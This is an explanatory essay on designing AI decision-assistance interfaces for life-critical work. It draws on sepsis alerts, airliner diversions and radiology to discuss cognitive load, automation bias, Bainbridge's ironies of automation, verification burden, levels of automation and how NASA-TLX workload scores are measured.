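# Designing interfaces for AI decision assistance in life-critical work: lowering cognitive load while keeping human checks effective

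## What decision assistance is and why it can add mental work

An AI system provides decision assistance when it supplies information, an assessment or a recommendation and a person decides what to do. Hospitals already use such systems, and companies and research institutes are developing them for cockpits and air traffic control. In these life-critical settings, a wrong or late decision can kill or seriously injure someone. The interface designer must decide what the person sees, when they see it, and how they can tell a good output from a bad one in the time available.

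A sepsis alert in a children's emergency department is a typical example of decision assistance. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, look much like those of an ordinary virus. Software estimates the risk from the child's record and displays a warning when it passes a threshold. The doctor, with other patients waiting, has a few minutes to decide whether to start treatment, order more tests or dismiss the warning. Human validation is the doctor's judgement that the software's output is good enough to act on for this child. It is separate from the testing that a manufacturer or regulator does before the software goes into use.

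Decision assistance can add mental work, although some designs avoid this. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, including one by Kandaswamy and colleagues on a sepsis alert in a US paediatric emergency department. Among 40 clinicians and nurses, the workload score rose from 43 to 57 on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that rates workload on six scales. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the department may account for some of the rise. Two simulation studies in the same review found lower workload with a decision aid.

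Decision assistance differs from systems that act by themselves, such as an autopilot holding a course. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes "assistance to human" level 1 of its scale for AI and "human-machine collaboration" level 2, as Nicholas Asher of the French research institute ANITI explained at the agency's AI Days in May 2023. Assistance also requires that people have time to judge the recommendation, because one that nobody has time to question works, in practice, like an automatic action. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the example of a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, where some failures develop within seconds and only an automatic response is fast enough.

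### Cognitive load and mental workload

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on a person's attention and working memory, which holds whatever the person is thinking about at the moment. Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, puts the capacity of working memory at about four or five items, which fade within 10 to 20 seconds unless rehearsed. A doctor weighing two diagnoses against a temperature, a blood pressure and a blood result is already at the limit, and an interruption can push one of them out. Experience helps because an experienced clinician takes in a familiar cluster of signs as one pattern, while a novice has to hold each sign separately.

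John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the late 1980s from studies of how learners solve problems. Its usual form divides load into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, and extraneous load comes from how it is presented. Germane load is the effort of building and refining schemas, the organised patterns in long-term memory that people use to recognise and interpret things. For the doctor with the feverish child, keeping several explanations in mind is intrinsic load, hunting through the record for the last blood pressure is extraneous load, and working out what this case teaches about the next one is germane load.

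It is unclear whether the three kinds of load add up to a total. Germane load does not come from the material or its presentation. A later view defines it as the capacity a person devotes to intrinsic load, so it shrinks when extraneous load grows and cannot be added to the other two as a separate amount. Greengrass acknowledges this view but keeps the three categories because they make diagnosis easier to analyse. Measurement has not settled the question. DeLeeuw and Mayer compared three common measures in 2008 and found that they responded differently to the three kinds of load. The dispute changes little for a designer, since extraneous load takes capacity away from the problem on either view.

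Extraneous load is also the part an interface can change directly. A better layout can put the blood pressure next to the alert, but it cannot make the child's condition less ambiguous. Intrinsic load falls only if the system takes over some of the task, for instance by estimating a risk for the doctor, who then has to judge the estimate. Making information easier to take in can also reduce germane load, which may be unwelcome because people remember material better the more they process it for meaning. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a plant from a display so clear that they could take it in without thinking.

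Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, usually speak of mental workload. Hart and Staveland, who created the NASA-TLX, described it in 1988 as the perceived relation between a person's mental capacity and the amount a task requires. The same task can therefore be more demanding for one person than for another. Christopher Wickens argued that this capacity consists of several pools, so that two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and a spoken one do.

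Too little load also harms performance. People with almost nothing to do become bored and less alert, and lose track of what is going on. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She also cites an experiment by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Help seems to be most useful when load is already high. The designer's aim is a level of work that keeps the person engaged and leaves spare capacity for an emergency.

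### Situation awareness and automation bias

The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the emergency department, a doctor might notice that the child's pulse has risen, realise that the fever alone does not explain it, and expect the blood pressure to fall. An alert can help the doctor perceive what is happening but leave them with a poorer understanding of it than a full examination would have given.

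Automation tends to reduce this awareness. Slides hosted by the US National Academies present a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li in which situation awareness fell as the degree of automation rose, even when the automation was working well. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a set of slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes the same point about AI and adds that people who are out of the loop are worse at taking over.

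Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion, or on the absence of one, even when other available evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion, as when a doctor treats for sepsis although the examination points to a virus. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses something the system did not flag, as when nobody rechecks a child who is getting worse because no alert appeared. In one fatal aviation example, the crew of the Korean Air Lines 747 that Soviet forces shot down in 1983 had relied on automation that was wrongly set up and never checked their progress manually.

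Psychologists suggest that people show the bias because they prefer the route that takes the least thought, credit automated aids with better analysis than their own, and put in less effort when they share a task. People can show it without being careless in the ordinary sense, and both experts and beginners do. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of automation that seems reliable, and it overlaps so much with automation bias that some researchers would merge the two.

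### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote *Ironies of Automation* mainly about process plants, with examples from flight decks. She begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which there may be little support. Most of the remaining work is monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

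Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but after months of watching a machine do it, may overcorrect and set the process swinging around its target. Knowledge fades too, since people retrieve it quickly only if they use it often, and they develop it only by using it and getting feedback on the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

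The operator takes over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

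Monitoring is harder than it looks. People can stay vigilant for only about half an hour, so an alarm has to watch for rare faults, and someone then has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. When a China Airlines flight lost power in one engine, the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft rolled and went into a steep descent.

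Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator cannot verify the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator, using more variables and more exact criteria. If human judgement was not good enough to make these decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them. She calls checking them "an impossible task". The most successful automated systems, in which people seldom need to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

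The paper is short, and much of it is reasoning from a handful of studies. Later writers have mostly extended it. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley finds Bainbridge's warnings still relevant and adds difficulties that AI brings, such as understanding the system and recognizing its limits. Hollnagel and Dekker object less to Bainbridge than to a premise of the field. In *The ironies of human factors* (2025), they argue that human factors specialists treat variability in human performance as a liability to control, even though few of their own remedies would work without it. On that view, a designer should protect the doctor's freedom to depart from the usual response, because handling unusual cases depends on it.

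### Verification burden

Bainbridge's operator watches a machine that controls the plant. With decision assistance, the person still decides every case, so their skills may decay more slowly, and they may know things that the system does not. The doctor can see how the child looks and ask the parents what has changed. These differences make what Bainbridge called an "impossible task" more manageable, but they do not remove it. The person must now judge the system's output as well as make the original decision. The verification burden is the mental work and time that checking AI outputs adds to a job.

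Assistance saves work only if checking the output and making any remaining decisions takes less effort than deciding alone. Bainbridge cites a study, reported by Ephrath in 1980, in which performance was worse with computer aid because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. The result comes from a conference talk, and Bainbridge gives no figures, but it is easy to see how this happens. A careful doctor who examines the child fully before looking at the alert does all the old work and then has to review the alert as well. Skipping that check would save effort but expose the doctor to automation bias.

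Some people respond by ignoring the system. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three departments found engaging with AI recommendations so demanding that they left them out of their final judgements. Nurses interviewed for *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* described having to cross-check false alarms and fabricated drug information, which used up some of the time the tools had saved. These accounts describe experience and do not measure workload. None of the 21 studies Gong and colleagues reviewed measured verification burden with a validated instrument, so the 14-point rise in the sepsis study cannot be attributed specifically to checking. Frequent interruptions could also have caused it.

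Gong and colleagues separate verification burden from extraneous load because they consider checking inherent in supervising an AI system and attribute extraneous load to poor design. But *Verified, not generated* (2026), which deals with AI study materials at a university, treats checking an AI explanation as extraneous to learning, and *The impact of AI service quality on researchers' work wellbeing* classifies "cognitive verification load" as a subtype of extraneous load. Much of the disagreement comes from the different tasks being considered. Checking whether an explanation is trustworthy diverts a student from understanding the concept, whereas checking whether a warning is right is a large part of a doctor's decision about whether to treat.

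Separating verification from extraneous load is more useful for life-critical work, though layout still affects how much effort a check takes. Suppose the alert is based on a raised level of lactate, a substance in the blood that often increases in sepsis. Opening three screens to find the value is extraneous load, which a better display removes. Working out whether infection or a recent seizure raised the lactate is verification, which the doctor has to do on any display. Reducing verification means changing the system so that it produces fewer outputs to judge, or outputs that the doctor has good reason to rely on.

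### Performance, interpretability and interaction

Asher's talk listed three challenges in building AI that pilots and controllers could trust as a collaborator: guaranteeing performance and robustness, making the AI interpretable to the user, and making interaction fluid and secure. He was referring to EASA's level 2, but human validation at level 1 also depends on all three.

Robustness is the degree to which an output stays correct when the input is disturbed or conditions change. A guarantee of robustness can leave the doctor with less to check. If tests have shown that the sepsis model stays accurate when a blood result is missing, the doctor has less reason to worry about that gap. But the doctor must still judge whether the output is correct for each patient. If a model is right 95 times in 100, the doctor has to find the five errors, and the average does not show which cases they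 are. A guarantee also covers only certain conditions, so the doctor needs to know whether this child falls within them.

Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Bainbridge argued that if operators must follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can follow, at a pace they can keep up with, even when a less transparent method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to find where the disagreement starts. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which making clinical decision support more interpretable raised cognitive load, in large part because of long text descriptions. An engineer examining a failure a week later can use pages of detail that would only delay a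 doctor.

For the interaction to work, the person must be able to question, postpone or reject an output in the time available, and must know who is doing what. Bainbridge cites Enstrom and Rouse's point that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, the same confusion arises as in a human team with no clear division of responsibility. She also quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that operators were willing to let the computer carry most of the responsibility for assigning tasks when the load was light, but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. They were therefore overriding it most when they had the least attention to spare for checking whether it was right.

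## Dividing the decision between the person and the system

Before choosing what to automate, a designer has to find out how people make the decision now. The usual method is cognitive task analysis, in which an analyst watches experienced people at work, asks them to talk through real cases, and records their goals, the cues they respond to, the time they have and the mistakes they tend to make. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this for sepsis treatment in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. They joined six intensive care teams on morning rounds, then interviewed clinicians about the day's hardest cases. Guidelines largely settled the early steps, such as starting antibiotics, and clinicians saw little use for AI there. Clinicians differed widely over how much fluid to give and when to withdraw treatment as a patient recovered.

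The same kind of analysis applies to an airliner circling near its destination, which thunderstorms have closed. The crew must land by 14:50 to keep their final fuel reserve. Airport A is 20 minutes away and has the airline's own staff, but a storm is moving towards it. Airport B is 35 minutes away and has clear weather and a longer runway, but nobody to look after the 180 passengers. The crew's first goal is to land safely with fuel to spare, and the passengers' onward journey is a much lower priority. Their cues are the fuel state, weather reports, runway conditions and what they hear from controllers and other crews. They could go wrong by relying on an old weather report, favouring the airport they know, or waiting too long in the hope that the destination will reopen.

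The time limit must be calculated separately for each option. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe a "Last Time To Decide" for power grid operators, which is the deadline minus the time an action takes to have its effect. For the crew, that gives 14:30 for airport A and 14:15 for airport B. If they also need five minutes to agree a plan and get clearance, the limits become 14:25 and 14:10. At 14:12 it is already too late to choose airport B, which has the better weather, even though the crew might feel they have more than half an hour left. If the display shows only the remaining fuel, they have to do this subtraction themselves for every airport.

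Other people affect the decision too. Mussi and colleagues ran a workshop with power grid, railway and air traffic organisations and found that all three sectors had to coordinate several operators, weigh conflicting objectives and act on uncertain forecasts. The diverting crew depend on controllers for a route and on cabin staff for updates on the passengers. An analyst who interviewed only pilots could miss information that never reaches the cockpit computer.

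### Finding where the load peaks

Mental work varies over the course of a task, so the analysis also has to show when people can spare attention for a system. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians in the United States and divided an emergency response into ten stages, from the dispatch call to the work after the hospital handover. For each stage, they listed the technology crews use and whether it occupies the eyes, ears, hands or voice. Almost all of it occupies the eyes and hands, which crews also need for the patient.

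The interviewees described tunnel vision on stressful calls, when concentrating on an urgent treatment made them miss other information. They coped by relying on training and written protocols. Fifteen of the 25 worried that AI would add to their cognitive load or disrupt their attention.

The crews in Hou and colleagues' study wanted AI help during assessment and treatment, when load peaks, but were reluctant to have it while they were taking in the scene and meeting the patient. The paper's table sorts their ideas into 11 groups. Ten of these would support assessment and treatment, while only two apply to arrival at the scene and three to the first contact with the patient. The table conflicts with the paper's statement that crews rarely envision AI during assessment and treatment at the scene. Many of the ideas were for limited jobs, such as calculating a dose, recording when a drug was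 given or showing the next step of a protocol, though crews also suggested support for diagnosis.

The interviewers had asked crews to imagine an AI that was 100% accurate. A perfect system needs no checking, so the answers leave out the work of checking and give little evidence of what crews would accept from a fallible one. Hou and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a system that only records data during a cardiac arrest, without prompts, and keeps active suggestions for calmer calls.

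The diverting crew's workload is likely to peak after they leave the hold, when they have only a few minutes to set up an unfamiliar approach, brief each other and talk to controllers. They have more attention to spare while circling, so the system should help them compare airports then and have the routine entries ready by the time they commit.

### Stages and levels of automation

Once the analyst has broken the decision down, the designer can assign each part to the person or the system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It divides them into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. In a hospital, software might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend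 a treatment and deliver the drug through an automatic pump.

Each stage can have its own level of automation. Software may make the diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor, or the reverse. A buyer therefore learns very little from hearing that a product is "partly automated". The designer compares possible divisions by how they affect mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do.

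Several scales describe how decisions can be divided between a person and a system. MITRE, a US research organisation, summarises one that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At the second, decision support, the system suggests and the person decides and acts. At the third, the system decides and acts if the person agrees, and at the fourth, it does so unless the person vetoes it. At the highest level, the person has no part.

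Requiring a person's agreement and giving them only a veto lead to different results when nobody answers, even though both can appear on screen as a message with two buttons. Suppose the system proposes airport B while both pilots are dealing with a call from the cabin. If the system needs their agreement, the aircraft keeps circling and may lose the chance to reach B. If they have only a veto, the aircraft leaves for B without anyone having judged the choice. The designer has to decide which outcome is less dangerous, and the answer may change as the deadline approaches.

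### What more automation does to performance

Automating more of the task usually improves results while the system works, and makes it harder for people to take over when it stops. Onnasch and colleagues found this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a higher level or a later stage as more automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

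When the automation worked, performance rose with the degree of automation (average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments). When it failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, they performed worse if they had previously had more automation (average tau of −0.34 across nine experiments). Of the 12 experiments that asked people to rate their workload, six found lower ratings with more automation, four found no relation and two found higher ratings. The average tau for workload, −0.24, was not statistically reliable, so designers cannot assume that automating more of a task will make the person's job feel easier.

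The largest difference appeared between systems that helped people assess a situation and systems that helped them choose an action. In the six experiments that included both kinds, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay aware enough to carry on by hand. They advise keeping people involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever it matters that they can take over. They also doubt the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree low enough to bring the benefits without risk.

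The −0.90 figure comes from at most six experiments, and Onnasch and colleagues made the comparison after the main analysis. Participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Decision aids also rarely break down completely and are more likely to keep working and give a plausible wrong answer. The meta-analysis included such cases, but it counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness and did not report it separately.

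Replying to Kaber, another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should move away from constrained artificial tasks. The stages are still a practical way to list what the system will do, but designers should test whether a particular division causes the predicted loss of skill or awareness in the people who will use it.

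The boundary between assessment and action suggests one way to divide the diversion decision, shown below, in which the system handles most of the first two stages and the crew handles the third.

| Stage | System | Crew | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects weather, runway and fuel data for each airport and shows the age of every report | Add what the system does not receive, such as news of a sick passenger | Collecting reports by hand is slow, and an old one is easy to overlook |
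| Analysing it | Calculates arrival fuel, landing distance and last time to decide | Check one result against a rough estimate and judge how the storm is moving | Calculations for several airports would overload working memory, and a rough estimate catches gross errors |
| Selecting a decision | Marks airports that break a fixed limit, names the limit and leaves the others unranked | Choose the airport | The choice can depend on facts outside the data, and making it prepares the crew to continue by hand |
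| Acting | Prepares the new route and loads it once the crew confirm | Confirm the airport and route, inform the controller and monitor the approach | Typing under pressure invites slips, and confirmation can stop a wrong route from taking effect |

When the system marks an airport as unsuitable, it already makes a small part of the decision. If it removed the airport from the list, the crew could not notice that an incorrect runway length had ruled it out. Keeping the airport visible, with the reason beside it, lets them question the limit.

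This division assumes that the crew have several minutes. If smoke enters the cabin, they may be better off with one recommended airport than with a comparison they have no time to read. The designer would then have to test that recommendation almost as strictly as an automatic action.

### Who contributes first

The third stage can be arranged in several ways. In the most familiar one, the system gives its recommendation first and the person accepts or rejects it. This is fast when the recommendation is right and the person can see why. The crew would start from "airport B" and look for reasons against it, but they might stop looking too soon. Hou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to look at the problem beforehand. Blind acceptance was less common when people had enough time after the suggestion arrived.

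Recommendations can also be wasted on people who have already decided. Sivaraman and colleagues note that experts under time pressure often recognise a pattern and settle on the first workable plan, so a second opinion may come too late to affect their decision. Emergency clinicians also report getting alerts about patients whose condition they already know. A system can therefore be most accurate on straightforward cases, where people need it least.

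Asking people for their judgement before showing them the system's advice keeps that judgement independent. Some of the intensive care doctors preferred this order and said they wanted to examine a patient's record before software pointed anything out. Deciding first saves no work, so any benefit must come from fewer errors. It may or may not prevent over-reliance. The crew could reasonably decide first at 13:50, but doing so at 14:09 would be wasteful.

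The person can also propose a plan and have the system check it. Mussi and colleagues describe railway control rooms in which an AI assistant could either explore alternative timetables or validate a dispatcher's own proposal. Similarly, a pilot could select airport A and learn that the aircraft would land there only three minutes before the storm. The pilot still makes the choice and only has to read about the option they care about, but the check doesn't show them airports they hadn't considered.

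In image reading, the AI can act as a second reader. Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and software could replace one of them or add a third opinion. The benefit depends on whether the software and the radiologists make different mistakes. Suppose a radiologist and a program each miss 20 of 100 cancers. About four cancers would be missed by both if their misses are unrelated, but as many as 20 could be if both tend to miss the same faint tumours. Someone also has to settle every disagreement, and comparing accuracy alone leaves out this new work.

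Screening software can also sort cases by risk and send them to different numbers of readers. In a hypothetical program where two radiologists read each of 10,000 mammograms, they do 20,000 readings in total. If the software marked 9,000 mammograms as low risk and these went to one reader, the total would fall to 11,000, a saving of 45%. This saving comes from the sorting threshold, and a radiologist may spend just as long on each image as before.

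The danger is that a cancer in the low-risk group, which no longer gets a second reader, will be missed. It may then be found only when the woman develops symptoms before her next screening. Doctors call this an interval cancer. Missed cancers take months or years to appear, so counting the cancers found at screening is not enough to judge the arrangement. A related design passes only low-confidence cases to a person, so it depends on how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy.

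Sorting suits work that arrives in large batches, where most cases are normal and a person can look at the difficult ones later. The crew have a single case and a deadline, so the only things to sort are the airports.

### Supporting the reasoning without a recommendation

Some systems leave out the recommendation and give people information that helps them think through the decision themselves. Sivaraman and colleagues call this information "reasoning cues". For each sepsis patient, their model found the 100 most similar patient records in a large intensive care database. The interfaces showed eight kinds of cue drawn from those records, including the patient's unusual features, the risk under a chosen treatment and how often other clinicians had given that treatment. Two of the cues named or recommended a treatment plan, so that the researchers could compare them with the others.

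Researchers tested seven interfaces with 25 doctors training as intensive care specialists. Each doctor thought aloud while deciding on four difficult cases, three with an AI interface and one without. The researchers coded what the doctors said and looked for points where a cue changed a doctor's thinking.

A flag for unusual features made doctors examine the case more closely. One patient had a history of heart valve disease, a reason not to give more fluid, but a recent scan showed no sign of it. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag spent extra time resolving this conflict and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. The flag led doctors to give more fluid, although the AI's data would have supported giving less.

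Doctors were also much more likely to consider a treatment when the interface mentioned it. For a man who probably had too much fluid in his body, several interfaces mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a mention, 12 considered giving diuretics, and nine of those 12 did. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The patient's original clinicians had not given diuretics at that point, but that does not show which choice was correct. Some doctors also dropped a plan when they saw that almost no other clinicians had followed it with similar patients.

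These results suggest that a system can influence a person's judgement even when it leaves out the recommendation. A list of options steers people towards the options on it, and a count of past decisions can act as a recommendation even if past practice was poor. Of the four stages, flagging an unusual feature supports analysis, while naming a plan already affects decision selection.

The study was qualitative, with only five or six decisions for each combination of case and interface. Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure accuracy, time or cognitive load, so it is unknown whether the cues led to better treatment, or whether reading several of them takes more effort than judging one recommendation. Some doctors complained about having to look at options that no reasonable colleague would choose. Others were frustrated when the interface had too little data on the plan they favoured.

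The doctors most valued concrete evidence about comparable patients when guidelines left a decision open. For routine decisions, they wanted the system only to confirm the guideline. The ambulance crews asked for more help with protocols, which fits their situation, since they may have to recall a rarely used procedure in a few seconds, whereas an intensive care team can discuss a patient on its rounds.

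Zhang and colleagues have studied this kind of support with pilots making diversion decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues summarise the work as showing that pilots could value a system while knowing that it did not capture every nuance of their decision, because they adapted it to their own purposes. They note that this evidence comes from pilots' perceptions, whereas their own study observed doctors reasoning through cases.

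A cockpit display built on reasoning cues could show the arrival fuel at each airport, flag an unusual report of poor braking at airport A, and show when each option will no longer be available. The sepsis results suggest caution about also showing where earlier crews diverted. If most of them chose A in ordinary storms, that information could draw this crew towards A when the storm is moving faster than usual.

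## Measuring cognitive load and what AI assistance has done to it

Researchers usually ask the crew whether a new diversion display saves them mental work. The most common questionnaire is the NASA-TLX, which people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and their own performance. Higher ratings are always worse, so a high performance rating means the person thinks they did badly.

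In the original version, people also judge how much each of the six subscales matters for the task. As *Quantifying the effects of training in lung transplantation* explains, they compare the subscales two at a time and pick the more important of each pair. A subscale's weight is the number of times a person picks it across the 15 pairs, from 0 to 5.

Suppose a pilot flies the diversion in a simulator and gives these answers:

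| Subscale | Rating (0–100) | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score is 970 divided by 15, or 64.7. Many researchers skip the weights and use the plain average, called the raw score, which here is 310 divided by 6, or 51.7. The raw score is lower mainly because physical demand, which the pilot considered irrelevant, counts for a sixth of it. Some researchers drop the physical item and average the other five ratings, which gives 60.

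The same pilot on the same flight can therefore score 51.7, 60 or 64.7. Someone who compares a raw score from one study with a weighted score from another could mistake this 13-point gap for the effect of an aid. Gong and colleagues cite 10 points as the smallest difference that matters in practice. Comparisons within one study are safer because all scores are calculated the same way, but the version used still affects the size of the measured effect. If an aid cut the pilot's mental demand from 80 to 60, the weighted score would fall by 6.7 points and the raw score by 3.3.

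*Assessment of Healthcare Provider Workload in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which raw and weighted scores correlated closely, so the two tend to rank tasks in the same order, though their levels can differ. Scoring also varies between studies. Some use ratings from 0 to 20, which *Assessing the human factors involved in chest compression with superimposed sustained inflation* multiplies by five to get a score out of 100. Others add up the ratings. Gong and colleagues' review includes totals of 221 and 461, which cannot be averages out of 100.

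### Measures that do not depend on the person's own rating

A questionnaire filled in after a task collects one judgement of the whole task, so it can miss a short peak in load. In *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* (Shah, Monkman and colleagues, 2026), 16 doctors held simulated video consultations while using a patient record system. Their raw NASA-TLX scores did not correlate significantly with the share of time they spent on the computer. But the recordings showed hesitant speech and face-touching, which the researchers treat as signs of stress or load, when doctors dealt with the computer and the patient together. One person coded these signs, in 18 of the 32 consultations, so they are only a hint that the questionnaire missed something.

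Researchers can measure spare capacity during a task by adding a second task. A pilot might press a button whenever a tone sounds, and slow or missed responses would suggest that flying the diversion leaves little attention to spare. But the extra task adds load, and the pilot may neglect either task to protect the other. The tone task may also miss visual overload if Wickens is right about separate pools of attention. Adding a distraction to a real emergency would be unsafe, so researchers sometimes time a task the person already has to do, such as answering radio calls.

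Pupils widen slightly with mental effort, but they respond much more strongly to light, so switching from a dark weather map to a white checklist can hide the effect. Eye trackers also record where a person looks and for how long. These records could show that a doctor accepted a sepsis alert without ever looking at the lactate result, but not whether a doctor who did look understood it. A long look may mean either difficulty or interest.

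Heart rate tends to rise under mental effort, and the interval between beats tends to vary less. Fear and physical exertion have similar effects, so these measures are hard to interpret in someone giving chest compressions. Electrodes on the scalp measure the brain's electrical activity, and optical sensors on the forehead measure oxygen in the brain's blood supply. Both can track changes during a task, but movement and speech disturb the signals, and people differ so much that researchers usually need a baseline for each person. None of these signals shows whether the effort is going into solving the patient's problem, checking the AI or finding the right screen.

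Time on task is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A radiologist who takes longer with an AI system may be confused by it or checking it carefully, and one who finishes sooner may have found the answer more easily or skipped the check.

### Why low reported load can accompany poor performance

The crew could cut their workload by accepting whichever airport the system recommends without checking the weather. They would truthfully rate mental demand and effort as low. If the system had used an old weather report, they might also rate their own performance as good, because they would not know what they had missed. A person with too little to do can also rate mental demand and effort as low while their attention drifts.

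*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) reports that load fell as automation increased on a factory press line, and that operators became slower and less accurate in unusual situations. The evidence is very weak because only three operators took part, the paper gives no figures for load or response time, and the experiment compared a plain interface with an explanatory one rather than different levels of automation. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues remains much better evidence on how people perform when automation fails.

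A useful aid can also raise load. The flag for unusual features made intensive care doctors look harder at a case. A workload score would have counted that extra effort against the flag, even if the doctors reached a better decision. Studies that measure load therefore also need to measure decision quality, preferably including cases where the aid is wrong.

### What the 2026 review found

Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. They used GRADE, a standard scale for how far a body of evidence can be trusted. They rated certainty as moderate for the finding that note-writing AI lowers cognitive load, and very low for the findings on imaging AI and decision support.

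Note-writing AI listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record. Thirteen of the 21 studies tested it, including a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues in which 238 doctors used one of two products or neither. Both products reduced the doctors' task load. Most of the other studies had no separate control group, and many of the users were volunteers who had adopted the software early.

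The evidence is also less consistent than the moderate rating suggests. Gong and colleagues could combine only two studies for each NASA-TLX subscale they pooled. The reduction averaged 1.29 standard deviations for both effort and mental demand. For effort, the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.16 to a reduction of 0.42. For mental demand, where the two studies differed more, it ran from a reduction of 3.64 to an increase of 1.07. The review rates the effort result as moderate certainty and the mental demand result as very low certainty, although mental demand is closer to what most people mean by cognitive load.

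These results provide little evidence about aids for urgent decisions, because note-writing software takes over a clerical job and a doctor can often correct the draft after the patient has left. The software may still replace some of the writing with checking. The studies lack a validated measure of verification burden, so they cannot show how much of the saving is lost to checking.

The review's figures are not always reliable, because its table and text sometimes disagree. For a note-writing study by Hudson and colleagues, the table gives a 60.7% reduction, but the text gives 46.6%, which is correct for a fall from 221.2 to 118.2. The table also lists PedsGuide, an aid for treating feverish infants, as lowering mental demand, but according to the discussion it did not. The original study reports resolve this conflict and others.

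### Studies of decision aids

*Prospective effects of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for prostate imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2023) is an observational study of radiologists in one German department. It covered 50 readings of prostate MRI scans before the department introduced AI detection software and 41 afterwards. The radiologists' ratings of workload and stress did not change significantly.

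Mean reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, or 47%, but only for scans that looked highly suspicious for cancer. Across all scans, total time per case rose from 17.0 to 18.8 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.51). In their table, Gong and colleagues attach that p-value to the NASA-TLX result and omit that the 47% increase applied only to suspicious scans. Radiologists may have spent the extra minutes comparing the software's findings with their own. But the scans before and after the software was introduced came from different patients, so the later suspicious cases may have been harder.

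A later prostate aid gave a different result. In *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection*, nine clinicians read the scans faster with the software, and their accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Using AI on these scans does not seem to inevitably slow reading. The paper also associates the software's routine use with "a 32% reduction in radiology workload", but that phrase may refer to the amount of work rather than to mental effort, so it cannot substitute for a NASA-TLX score.

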